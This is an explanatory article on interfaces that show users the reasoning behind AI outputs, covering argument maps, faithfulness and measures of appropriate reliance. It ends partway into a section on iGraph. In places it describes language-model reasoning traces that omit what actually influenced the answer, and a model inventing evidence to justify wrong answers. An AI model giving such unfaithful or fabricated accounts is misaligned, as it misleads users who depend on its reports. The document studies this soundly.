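# Interfaces that show users the causal and logical structure of AI outputs

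## What these interfaces show and what they are for

A person who gets an answer from an AI system has to decide whether to act on it. Some interfaces also show the statements behind the answer and the links between them, such as which premise supports a conclusion, which step led to another, and which piece of input made the difference. The AI systems range from credit-scoring models, which turn a few facts about an applicant into a decision, to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write text. For all of them, the extra display should help the person accept the answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

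An answer alone gives users little help in judging whether it is right, because a language model's wrong answers tend to sound as fluent and sure as its right ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. The 25 people who saw only the answer judged correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They accepted about 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. People who said they already knew the solution to a problem judged correctly 80% of the time, so the people who could check a bare answer were mainly those who hardly needed it. The groups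 are small, and the researchers deliberately made half the answers wrong, which is a harsher setting than most products.

### What appears on the screen

The most common addition is a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a language model produces before or with its answer. It usually appears in a panel beside the answer, as running text or numbered steps. A trace for a loan application might read, "The applicant earns £30,000 a year. The repayments would be £900 a month. That is more than a third of her income, so the application should be refused." In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it, which can be a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions, or a template filled in with the details of the case. Often users do not see the trace itself. According to Palod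 and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead.

An argument map is a diagram whose nodes are statements and whose links mean "supports" or "objects to". In a map of a loan decision, "Refuse the loan" is at the top. A green arrow connects "Her income is low" to it as support, and a red arrow connects "She has never missed a payment" to it as an objection. A reader can see that nothing on the map answers the objection, a gap that is easy to miss in a paragraph.

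A counterfactual is a statement of what the output would have been if some input or step had been different. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), is a bank that denied you a loan because your income was £30,000 but would have offered you one at £45,000. In their definition, the system would have returned a different score if certain variables had had different values and everything else had stayed constant. An interface can show this as a single sentence or as a slider that the user drags until the decision changes. The user doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

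### Three things a link can mean

If a screen shows "Income is low" with an arrow to "Loan refused", or joins the two with "because", a reader can interpret the link in three ways.

The explanation "the loan was refused because the applicant's income is low" can be a logical claim that, under the bank's lending rules, a low income is a reason to refuse. Anyone with the rules and the application can check this without using the model. It can also be a causal claim about the model, that a different income in the input would have produced a different output. Checking this requires changing the income and running the model again. Or it can be a claim about the world, that low income causes people to miss repayments. Checking this requires evidence about borrowers, which studying the model cannot provide.

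Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a bank's rules require a minimum income of £40,000, and an applicant earns £30,000. An arrow from her low income to the refusal is logically correct, because under the rules her income supports refusing her. It is wrong about the model, because the refusal depended on her postcode. The model still refuses her with £60,000 in the income field, but approves her with a different postcode. The arrow is also wrong about the borrowers, because this bank collects repayments straight from wages, so its poorer borrowers miss no more payments than its richer ones.

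Suppose instead that the rules count only savings and repayment history, while the deductions from wages remain. This time the model does respond to income, and it approves the loan at an income of £45,000. It learned this from past decisions in which loan officers turned low earners away. The arrow now describes the model correctly, but low income is not a reason for refusal under the rules, and it still does not lead to missed payments.

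In the remaining case, there are no wage deductions, so the bank's low-earning borrowers do fall behind because their pay is low. But this applicant has a guarantor who has deposited the full sum, and under the rules staff must disregard income in such cases. The model again based its decision on postcode. The arrow is correct about borrowers, but it neither justifies this refusal nor explains how the model reached it.

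An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs the logical reading, an applicant who wants to know what to change before trying again needs the one about the model, and a manager rewriting the lending rules needs the one about borrowers. The two causal readings are the easiest to confuse, since both are claims about what would happen if something changed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes causal explanation this way, following the philosopher James Woodward. The reading about the model concerns a change to the number in the input field, while the one about borrowers concerns a change to the person's pay. Wachter and colleagues say their counterfactuals concern only what the system believes, which "need not reflect reality". They give the example of someone who thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The belief explains why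 they trust that person, but it is no evidence that Capricorns are more trustworthy.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction was already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

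Neither "plausible" nor "faithful" means "correct". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can still come with a faithful account of how the model reached it. The user can find the mistake in such an account, whereas a plausible but unfaithful one can hide it.

Users cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each output, but highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although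 every highlight misdescribes the model. Such a display might be worth having for someone who only has to accept or reject an answer, but it would be useless or harmful to someone who must repair the model or defend its decision in court.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify, and they prefer to ask whether one is faithful enough for a given use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can differ between models or tasks.

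### From replayed rules to generated text

Faithful explanations were once much easier to produce. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. The best-known early example is MYCIN, developed by a Stanford group in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. The team then made it print English, and Randall Davis turned it into the command WHY and added HOW. Both commands drew on a "history tree", a record of each goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which the program asks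 whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY and gets Rule 37, under which an infection from outside the hospital, combined with three findings already established, would point to a certain family of bacteria with a certainty of 0.8. A second WHY gives the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW shows the basis for a finding. For one finding it displays the rule that established it, and for another it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

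The replay left out the reasons behind MYCIN's rules, as William Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students from them. One rule, Clancey recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program contained none of this reasoning. WHY could truthfully show that the rule had fired, which is the causal link inside the system, but not the causal link in the body that made the rule a good one. Some behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried rules in the order people had entered them, and that order often determined which question came first. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field's history, nobody considered the missing justifications a defect at first, because any readable explanation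 from a recorded run was already an achievement.

MYCIN's explanations were translations of the rules it ran, and designers lost this when learned models replaced rules. Learned models don't need anyone to write the rules down, and they have often outperformed expert systems, as *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) recounts. But they contain nothing like Rule 37 to print. Even the toy network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student has 941 adjustable weights. A printout of those weights would be a perfectly faithful record but would explain nothing to the student. Someone has to produce the explanation separately and then check whether it is true.

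*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model's reasoning trace is not a record of its steps, although it reads like one and so can seem to bring back the old replay. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text so far is all that it carries from one token to the next. The paper compares it to a person at a whiteboard who can add only one word every ten seconds before her memory is wiped. She would write down results she needs later but not how she got them, and she might use a private shorthand. The paper also describes a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but they do not show a reader how it does so. A variant could add ten to every number it stores and subtract ten at the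 end, and the reader would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

So a trace can help cause the answer even if it doesn't mean the same thing to the model as it does to us. The analogy shows only that this can happen. Levy and colleagues base their claim that it does happen on experiments in which the trace omitted something that had influenced the model's answer, and on evidence that readers are poor at identifying which steps depended on which.

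### Trust and reliance

Misplaced trust in automation was a problem long before language models. In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, reviewed cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots left an autopilot in control while it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what you then do. The two can differ, as when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people accept.

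Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. Wischnewski (2023) describes this as a match between a system's perceived and actual trustworthiness. Overreliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Some papers call these over-trust and under-trust, although each is a behavior rather than an attitude.

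Trust needs to match reliability on individual answers as well as on average. Someone who accepts half the answers of a system that is right half the time looks well calibrated, even if she picks them by tossing a coin. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the system can do. A display of reasoning is meant to improve resolution by showing the user something that differs between good and bad answers. Researchers have several formulas for measuring how well people tell the two apart.

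### What a designer has to decide

Scott and colleagues advised builders of expert systems to begin by deciding which types of question the system should be able to answer, and the advice still holds. Asking users what they want is not enough to make that decision. Physicians surveyed by MYCIN's developers, 200 in all, rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant, but users who want explanations may not judge better with them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by the same developers, lists both understanding and persuasion as reasons for explanation. A display that persuades equally well whether the answer is right or wrong will add to overreliance. A safer design target is something the user does, such as rejecting more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. A more demanding target is error localization, which means naming the step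 at which the reasoning goes wrong.

The source of a link limits what it can mean. A program can extract links such as "supports" and "objects to" from the text of a trace, but these are logical links at best. Links about what affects the model's output require changing its inputs or steps and running it again. Links about the world require outside evidence. If an arrow does not show which kind of link it is, users will decide for themselves what it means.

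The next choice is the format, which can be plain text, separate steps or a diagram. The main consideration is how much time and effort a user needs to check an output with the interface. A diagram with forty boxes may take longer to check than the paragraph it replaced.

The designer can then add checks and controls. An automatic checker might flag doubtful steps, or the user might strike out a premise and ask for a new answer. These controls make it more important that the links shown match how the model reached its answer. If the model never used the premise, striking it out changes nothing, and the user may conclude without good reason that the answer is robust.

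The last step is a test with users, on both right and wrong answers. One group should see only the answer, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether the display improved people's judgments.

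## Measuring whether users trust the right answers

Before building a display, a team should decide which user decisions it has to change, and by how much. For example, the goal could be for users to reject half of the wrong answers instead of a fifth, while rejecting no more than one in ten right answers. The team can test this by counting the right and wrong answers users reject, whereas "users will understand the model better" is too vague to test.

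### Counting decisions

Suppose two people check the same 20 answers from a model, 14 right and 6 wrong. User A accepts 13 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. User B accepts 10 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Whenever either user rejects a wrong answer, she finds the right one herself. The table applies four formulas that *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used to compare argument maps with text.

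| Measure | Formula | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers | 14/20 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Overreliance | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers | 5/6 = 83% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Underreliance | right answers rejected ÷ all right answers | 1/14 = 7% | 4/14 = 29% |
| Error correction | wrong answers replaced with the right one ÷ all wrong answers | 1/6 = 17% | 4/6 = 67% |

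Both users score 70% on appropriate trust, as would someone who accepted all 20 answers without reading them. The score doesn't show that A accepted five of the six wrong answers, while B rejected four of them but also rejected four right answers.

This happens in real studies too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

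Error correction is a stricter measure than rejection. On a question with five options, a user can reject the model's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

Error localization is an even stricter measure. It is the share of all wrong answers for which the user names the faulty step. If B rejects four of the six wrong answers and names the right step in three of them, her score is 3/6, or 50%. Dividing by the four she rejected would give 75%, but someone who caught only the most obvious error would score 100% by that formula.

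Localization should be reported with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound steps that the user marks as doubtful, because a user who marks every step will always include the faulty one. Suppose each of the 20 answers has eight steps and each wrong answer has one faulty step, which leaves 154 sound steps. If B marks ten of those, her false-alarm rate is only 6%. But ten of her thirteen marks are on sound steps, so anyone who acts on them will waste most of the effort. When errors are rare, the share of marks that fall on sound steps is also worth reporting.

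### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell whether B is better than A at spotting errors or only more suspicious. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. It assumes that each answer leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers leave a better impression on average, but the impressions left by right and wrong answers overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The user accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold.

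The distance between the centers of the curves is the sensitivity, written d′. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to AI advice:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For A, d′ is 1.47 − 0.97, or about 0.5. For B, it is 0.57 − (−0.43), or about 1.0, so B distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better. The criterion is about −1.2 for A and −0.1 for B, and a negative value means a tendency to accept answers.

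Now suppose the team adds a warning banner that makes A more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With d′ still at 0.5 and a neutral criterion, she would accept about 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Her overreliance would have halved, but her underreliance would have risen from 7% to 40%, so a report that covered only overreliance would make the banner look like a success.

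With so few wrong answers, d′ is unreliable for any one person. If B had accepted one more wrong answer, her d′ would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.57. If A had accepted the sixth wrong answer, the formula would have given no usable result, since z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, adding one half to each count and one to each total, and recommends estimating sensitivity across several test items.

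The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on the losses and gains from each outcome, which the same paper combines in a formula. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, and correct decisions bring no gain, a user should reject any answer with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being wrong. With those weights, A's mistakes add up to a loss of 51 units and B's to 24. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, A and B each lose 6 units.

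Berger and colleagues fitted this model to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. Applying the model's formulas to those pooled rates gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. Four of the datasets included explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination with them.

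### What the user would have answered alone

When B accepts a wrong answer, the AI may have misled her, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. The formulas so far cannot distinguish these. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer first, then show the AI's advice and let them revise. They use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

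Relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times she began wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = times the user kept her right answer ÷ times she began right and the advice was wrong

Suppose B began with a wrong answer on 8 of the 14 questions the AI got right, and switched to the right answer on 4 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 4/8, or 50%. On the 6 questions the AI got wrong, she began with the right answer 5 times and kept it 4 times, so her relative self-reliance is 4/5, or 80%. On the remaining question, she began with the same wrong answer as the AI, so only one of the two wrong answers she accepted came from following the AI.

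Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlights and 69% with them. The researchers treat this as no change, but with standard errors of about 3 points, they could not rule out a modest fall.

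They interpret the 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, which seems too generous. Keeping a right answer 72% of the time means abandoning it for wrong advice 28% of the time, and people switched to right advice 30% of the time. So without highlights, people switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who mostly ignores advice will have high relative self-reliance even if they can't tell right advice from wrong, so the 72% should be read alongside the 30%.

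### Comparing users with the best they could have done

All of these formulas score each decision by its outcome. If a model is right 99% of the time and users cannot detect its errors, accepting every answer is sensible, but it counts as 100% overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined appropriate reliance well.

Another method, from decision theory, compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a baseline, which is the score from always following the AI or from never following it, whichever is higher. On B's 20 questions, the AI alone got 14 right and her first answers got 11 right, so the baseline is 14. The benchmark is the score of someone who picks the better answer every time the two differ. Here it is 19,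 because both were wrong on only one question. Working together could therefore improve on the baseline by at most 5 right answers. B finished with 14, so she gained none.

To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal decision-maker would score if she had to side with the AI exactly as often as the real user did. B sided with it in 5 of 13 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to side with it five times would do so only where the AI was right, keep her own answer on the five questions where it was wrong, and score 16. The drop from 19 to 16 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The drop from 16 to 14 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. B's larger loss came from following the AI too rarely, even though her overreliance in the first table was 33%.

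The benchmark of 19 assumes a user who always knows which answer is better, which no real user does. Guo and colleagues used this kind of generous estimate in their main analysis, then checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

The method can change what a designer does next. In an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues saw no improvement from explanations and suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. These users needed help seeing which answers were likely to be wrong, and a warning to trust the AI less would have done little for them.

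### Confidence as well as decisions

Accept-or-reject decisions don't record how confident users are in each answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which users normally don't see.

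They used two measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If a user says 90% for a group of answers of which 60% are right, that group's gap is 30 points. The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a user gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A user who said 70% for each of the 20 answers above would have zero calibration error, even though those ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

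People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people also believed the models were right more often than they were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so adding text to an interface may do the same. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the explanation's wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure") matched the model's probability, both gaps narrowed. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are old now, so the gaps may have changed in size, but the measures work for any model that can supply a probability.

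### Why questionnaires are not enough

Trust questionnaires usually ask about the system as a whole, and the ratings predict behavior poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on the AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the rate of switching to correct advice was nine percentage points higher with highlights than without, but average trust was nearly the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlights and 4.45 without.

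People may not distinguish between the things they are asked to rate. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK evaluated an AI's assessments of skin lesions. For each case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and they had trouble telling these apart.

Ratings of clarity and preference can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that users made worse judgments with the format they preferred. Ratings are still worth collecting because people won't open a panel they dislike, but ratings cannot show that the panel works.

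### Setting up a fair test

Asking users for an initial answer makes Schemmer and colleagues' measure possible and exposes mistakes that they would have made anyway. But it also changes the behavior being measured. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must commit to an answer first, so a study with initial answers may understate overreliance in a product that doesn't ask for them. Adding a group that sees the AI's output straight away is one remedy. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant to isolate the explanation's effect, in which participants can see the model's prediction before their first answer and get the explanation only afterwards.

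The wrong answers can be the model's own mistakes or planted ones. Users will face real mistakes, including subtle ones that nobody would think to invent. Planted mistakes let the researcher control where the fault is, which makes it much easier to score whether users can find it. Wang and colleagues had a model write reasoning for randomly chosen wrong answers, then picked test questions to match the mix of faults they had found in a larger sample. But a model may produce different reasoning when it is given a wrong answer to justify than when it reaches one itself, so a team that plants errors should include some real ones for comparison.

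The share of wrong answers in a test can determine whether A or B scores higher. If both keep the same habits and half the answers are wrong, appropriate trust is 55% for A and 69% for B. If only one answer in twenty is wrong, A scores 89% and B 71%. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier with 86% accuracy but chose reviews so that half its advice was wrong. This gave them many errors to study, but made the advice much less accurate than the classifier's usual output. At a more realistic error rate of 5%, a participant must read 100 answers to see five errors. Reporting overreliance and underreliance separately lets readers recalculate the total for another error rate, but only approximately, because people who keep seeing errors grow more suspicious.

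Different control groups test different things. A plain-text version with the same content shows whether the format matters. Wang and colleagues generated their diagrams and text from one argument map, so neither group had better arguments to read, but they did not include a group that saw only the answer. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend showing such a group the model's confidence along with its prediction. Confidence is easy to display, and a more elaborate explanation is hard to justify if it works no better.

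Ventura and colleagues divided their material into five sets of 15 cases, and the set a participant saw explained substantially more of the variation in the results than what the researchers had told participants about the AI. Researchers comparing versions of a display should therefore test them all on the same cases.

The task has to leave room for people and AI together to do better than the AI alone. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, which Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Always following the AI would have beaten the average performance of every group, so no display could realistically have made the combination better than the AI alone. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also want realistic material, answers that are useful outside the laboratory, and questions that take people some effort. Of 53 language datasets made for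 research on explanations, they judged 17 suitable for studying reliance, and only 4 of those had more than trivial stakes and no quality problems.

### Inconsistent practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed method. Ten graded final decisions by whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Two used a third scheme, which classifies the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or harmful. A user who replaces her own wrong answer with the AI's right one shows "appropriate reliance" under the first scheme, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

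The same word can also stand for different fractions. The overreliance formula in the review's appendix counts the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides by all initial disagreements. For B that is 1/13, or 8%. Dividing instead by the cases where she began right and the AI was wrong gives 1/5, or 20%. The formula in the first table gave 33%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the AI's, whether or not the AI was right. It is 90% for A and 60% for B.

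Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so some could have credited a display for making people reject more answers, whether right or wrong. Twenty used a two-step procedure with an initial answer, twenty used participants without special expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have mostly tested these measures on classification tasks with a fixed right answer. A language model's report can be partly right, and a user may keep two paragraphs and rewrite the third. For such output, a team has to divide the text into separate claims or steps before it can count what users accepted.

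Until researchers agree on common measures, studies can report the raw counts of right and wrong answers people saw, their initial judgments, and their final choices. Readers can then calculate whichever fraction they prefer.

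## Turning a model's stated reasoning into a diagram

Dividing a text into claims is also the first step in drawing it as an argument map. A program then labels each claim's role in the argument, links the claims, shortens them, arranges them on the screen and hides whatever the user doesn't need yet. A language model usually makes most of these decisions, often a different model from the one whose reasoning the user wants to check.

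### A short trace mapped by hand

Suppose an AI system answers a question about a broken laptop with this trace: "Maya bought the laptop on 10 March 2025, and the warranty runs for two years from purchase. The screen failed on 4 February 2026, so the warranty was still in force. Let me double-check the dates. Yes, that's right. She had opened the case to add memory, but the terms allow that. So the manufacturer must repair the screen for free."

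This needs to be split more finely than by sentence, because the first sentence contains two claims and the second contains a fact and a conclusion. The two sentences about double-checking don't support any claim. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eight types of statement in long traces and would label these two "planning" and "reflection". An argument map can omit them, which leaves seven claims.

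| | Statement | Role | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya bought the laptop on 10 March 2025 | Premise | Supports 4 |
| 2 | The warranty runs for two years from purchase | Premise | Supports 4 |
| 3 | The screen failed on 4 February 2026 | Premise | Supports 4 |
| 4 | The warranty was in force when the screen failed | Sub-conclusion | Supports 7 |
| 5 | Maya opened the case to add memory | Premise | Objects to 7 |
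| 6 | The terms allow owners to add memory | Premise | Objects to 5 |
| 7 | The manufacturer must repair the screen for free | Conclusion | |

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test the links. It defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to verify it, but would not be if any of them were removed. Statements 1, 2 and 3 pass this test for statement 4 because all three together are enough to verify it, and no two of them are.

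Statement 7 fails the test. A reader could accept the other six statements and still reject it, because a warranty can exclude some kinds of screen damage. The argument depends on an eighth statement, "The warranty covers this kind of screen failure", which isn't in the trace. That statement may well be false if Maya dropped the laptop.

The word "So" makes the last step sound natural in the paragraph, but the map shows that the only support for a free repair is a box about dates. A designer can draw the missing premise as an empty box with a dashed outline, so that Maya knows what to look up. Someone still has to ask whether each arrow is good enough, and although the map breaks that into small questions, they can still be hard. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in traces, reports that subtle logical errors still took users more time and sometimes required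 knowledge of the subject.

The arrows also need to show whether premises work together or separately. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent ones, which are independent reasons for it. Statements 1 to 3 are linked. If each had its own arrow, a user might think that the other two would still support statement 4 if one were false.

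The remaining steps make the map quicker to read. Statement 4 could shrink to "warranty – in force on – 4 February 2026", with statements 1 to 3 hidden until the user opens it. Statement 7 could shrink to "manufacturer – must repair – screen", but this omits "for free", so the full sentence should appear when the user points at the box.

### Finding the links automatically

Identifying the links between statements is the hardest part for a program. The system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* prompts a language model for the main conclusion and then for the statements that support or attack it. It repeats the second prompt for each statement it finds until it finds no more.

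Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model for the premises of a reasoning step. One is to ask for all the premises at once, and the other is to ask separately whether each earlier step is a premise. In one of their comparisons, GPT-4o found 99% of the premises with separate questions and 94% with a single question. But 25% of the premises it named were wrong with separate questions, compared with 11% with a single question.

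Asking a separate question about each pair of statements also becomes impractical for long traces. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 456 statements in traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B on problems from a mathematics competition, which makes more than 100,000 pairs. They ask one question per statement instead.

### Graphionale: building the map first

Before building Graphionale, Wang and colleagues showed a rough version to ten people at their own institution, all of whom used language models daily. Each person read text explanations for two common-sense questions, switched to diagrams of the same explanations and sketched improvements. The researchers took four design goals from these sessions:

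- Boxes should contain keywords, with full text available as a fallback. Participants found that boxes full of sentences were no quicker to read than a paragraph.
- The map should follow the way people choose between answers, which is to rule out some options and compare the rest.
- Colors, symbols and labels should show at a glance what supports or opposes what.
- The map should stay small and reveal detail on demand. One participant suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes each.

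These are the preferences of ten experienced users, and the sessions did not test whether following them improves anyone's judgment. Designing the map to match how people make decisions may also make it a less accurate picture of how the model does. One participant dismissed some terms in an explanation as a hallucination because they had nothing to do with the answer options. If the model did rely on irrelevant terms, a map without them would be easier to read, but users would lose a useful warning.

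In the finished system, GPT-5.4 receives a question and an answer, but no reasoning trace, and writes an argument for that answer directly as a map. The prompt calls for as few boxes as possible, each containing one claim written as a full sentence. Each box is a premise, a sub-conclusion or the conclusion, and each arrow shows support or an objection.

To rule out options, the model creates a box such as "Choices 2 to 7 could be the answer". It draws an objection arrow from the evidence to this box, and another from this box to the final answer. A user who hasn't learned the convention could mistake the second arrow for a reason to doubt the answer. The prompt also requires a separate arrow for each premise, so the map doesn't show which premises support a conclusion only in combination.

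A second prompt compresses each sentence into a subject, a predicate and an object. For example, a sentence that eliminates choices 0, 3 and 7 because their size doesn't match becomes "choices 0,3,7 – eliminated by – size mismatch". Sentences that don't fit this pattern get a label of at most six words. A third prompt turns the full map into text, with headings for the conclusions, bullet points for the premises and words such as "however" for objections. Users can open and close branches, and point at a box to see the full sentence.

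Two coders checked 180 diagrams, covering 30 questions in each of six categories of verbal and visual puzzles. In each category, the model had to justify the right answer to 20 questions and a randomly chosen wrong answer to the other 10.

| Diagrams | Fault | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 180 | Structural fault | 5 | 2.8% |
| 120 for right answers | Redundant steps | 15 | 13% |
| 120 for right answers | Claims nobody could verify | 10 | 8% |
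| 60 for wrong answers | Missing evidence | 10 | 17% |
| 60 for wrong answers | False or invented evidence | 26 | 43% |
| 60 for wrong answers | Wrong inference from valid evidence | 30 | 50% |

The structural faults were all extra arrows in one type of logic puzzle. The unverifiable claims were about fine visual details that the coders could not confirm from the picture. Some diagrams for wrong answers had more than one fault. These three faults almost never appeared in the diagrams for right answers.

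The 2.8% figure shows that the model followed the drawing rules, but not that its arguments were sound. At least 55 of the 60 diagrams for wrong answers had no structural fault. Wang and colleagues also revised their prompts after seeing the coders' early findings and report only the results after revision, so new kinds of question may produce more faults. Missing evidence is probably the hardest fault for users to notice, because nothing on the screen shows it.

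### iGraph: tags and templates

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues designed iGraph for school mathematics, where a link can be a piece of arithmetic (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2026). One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long.

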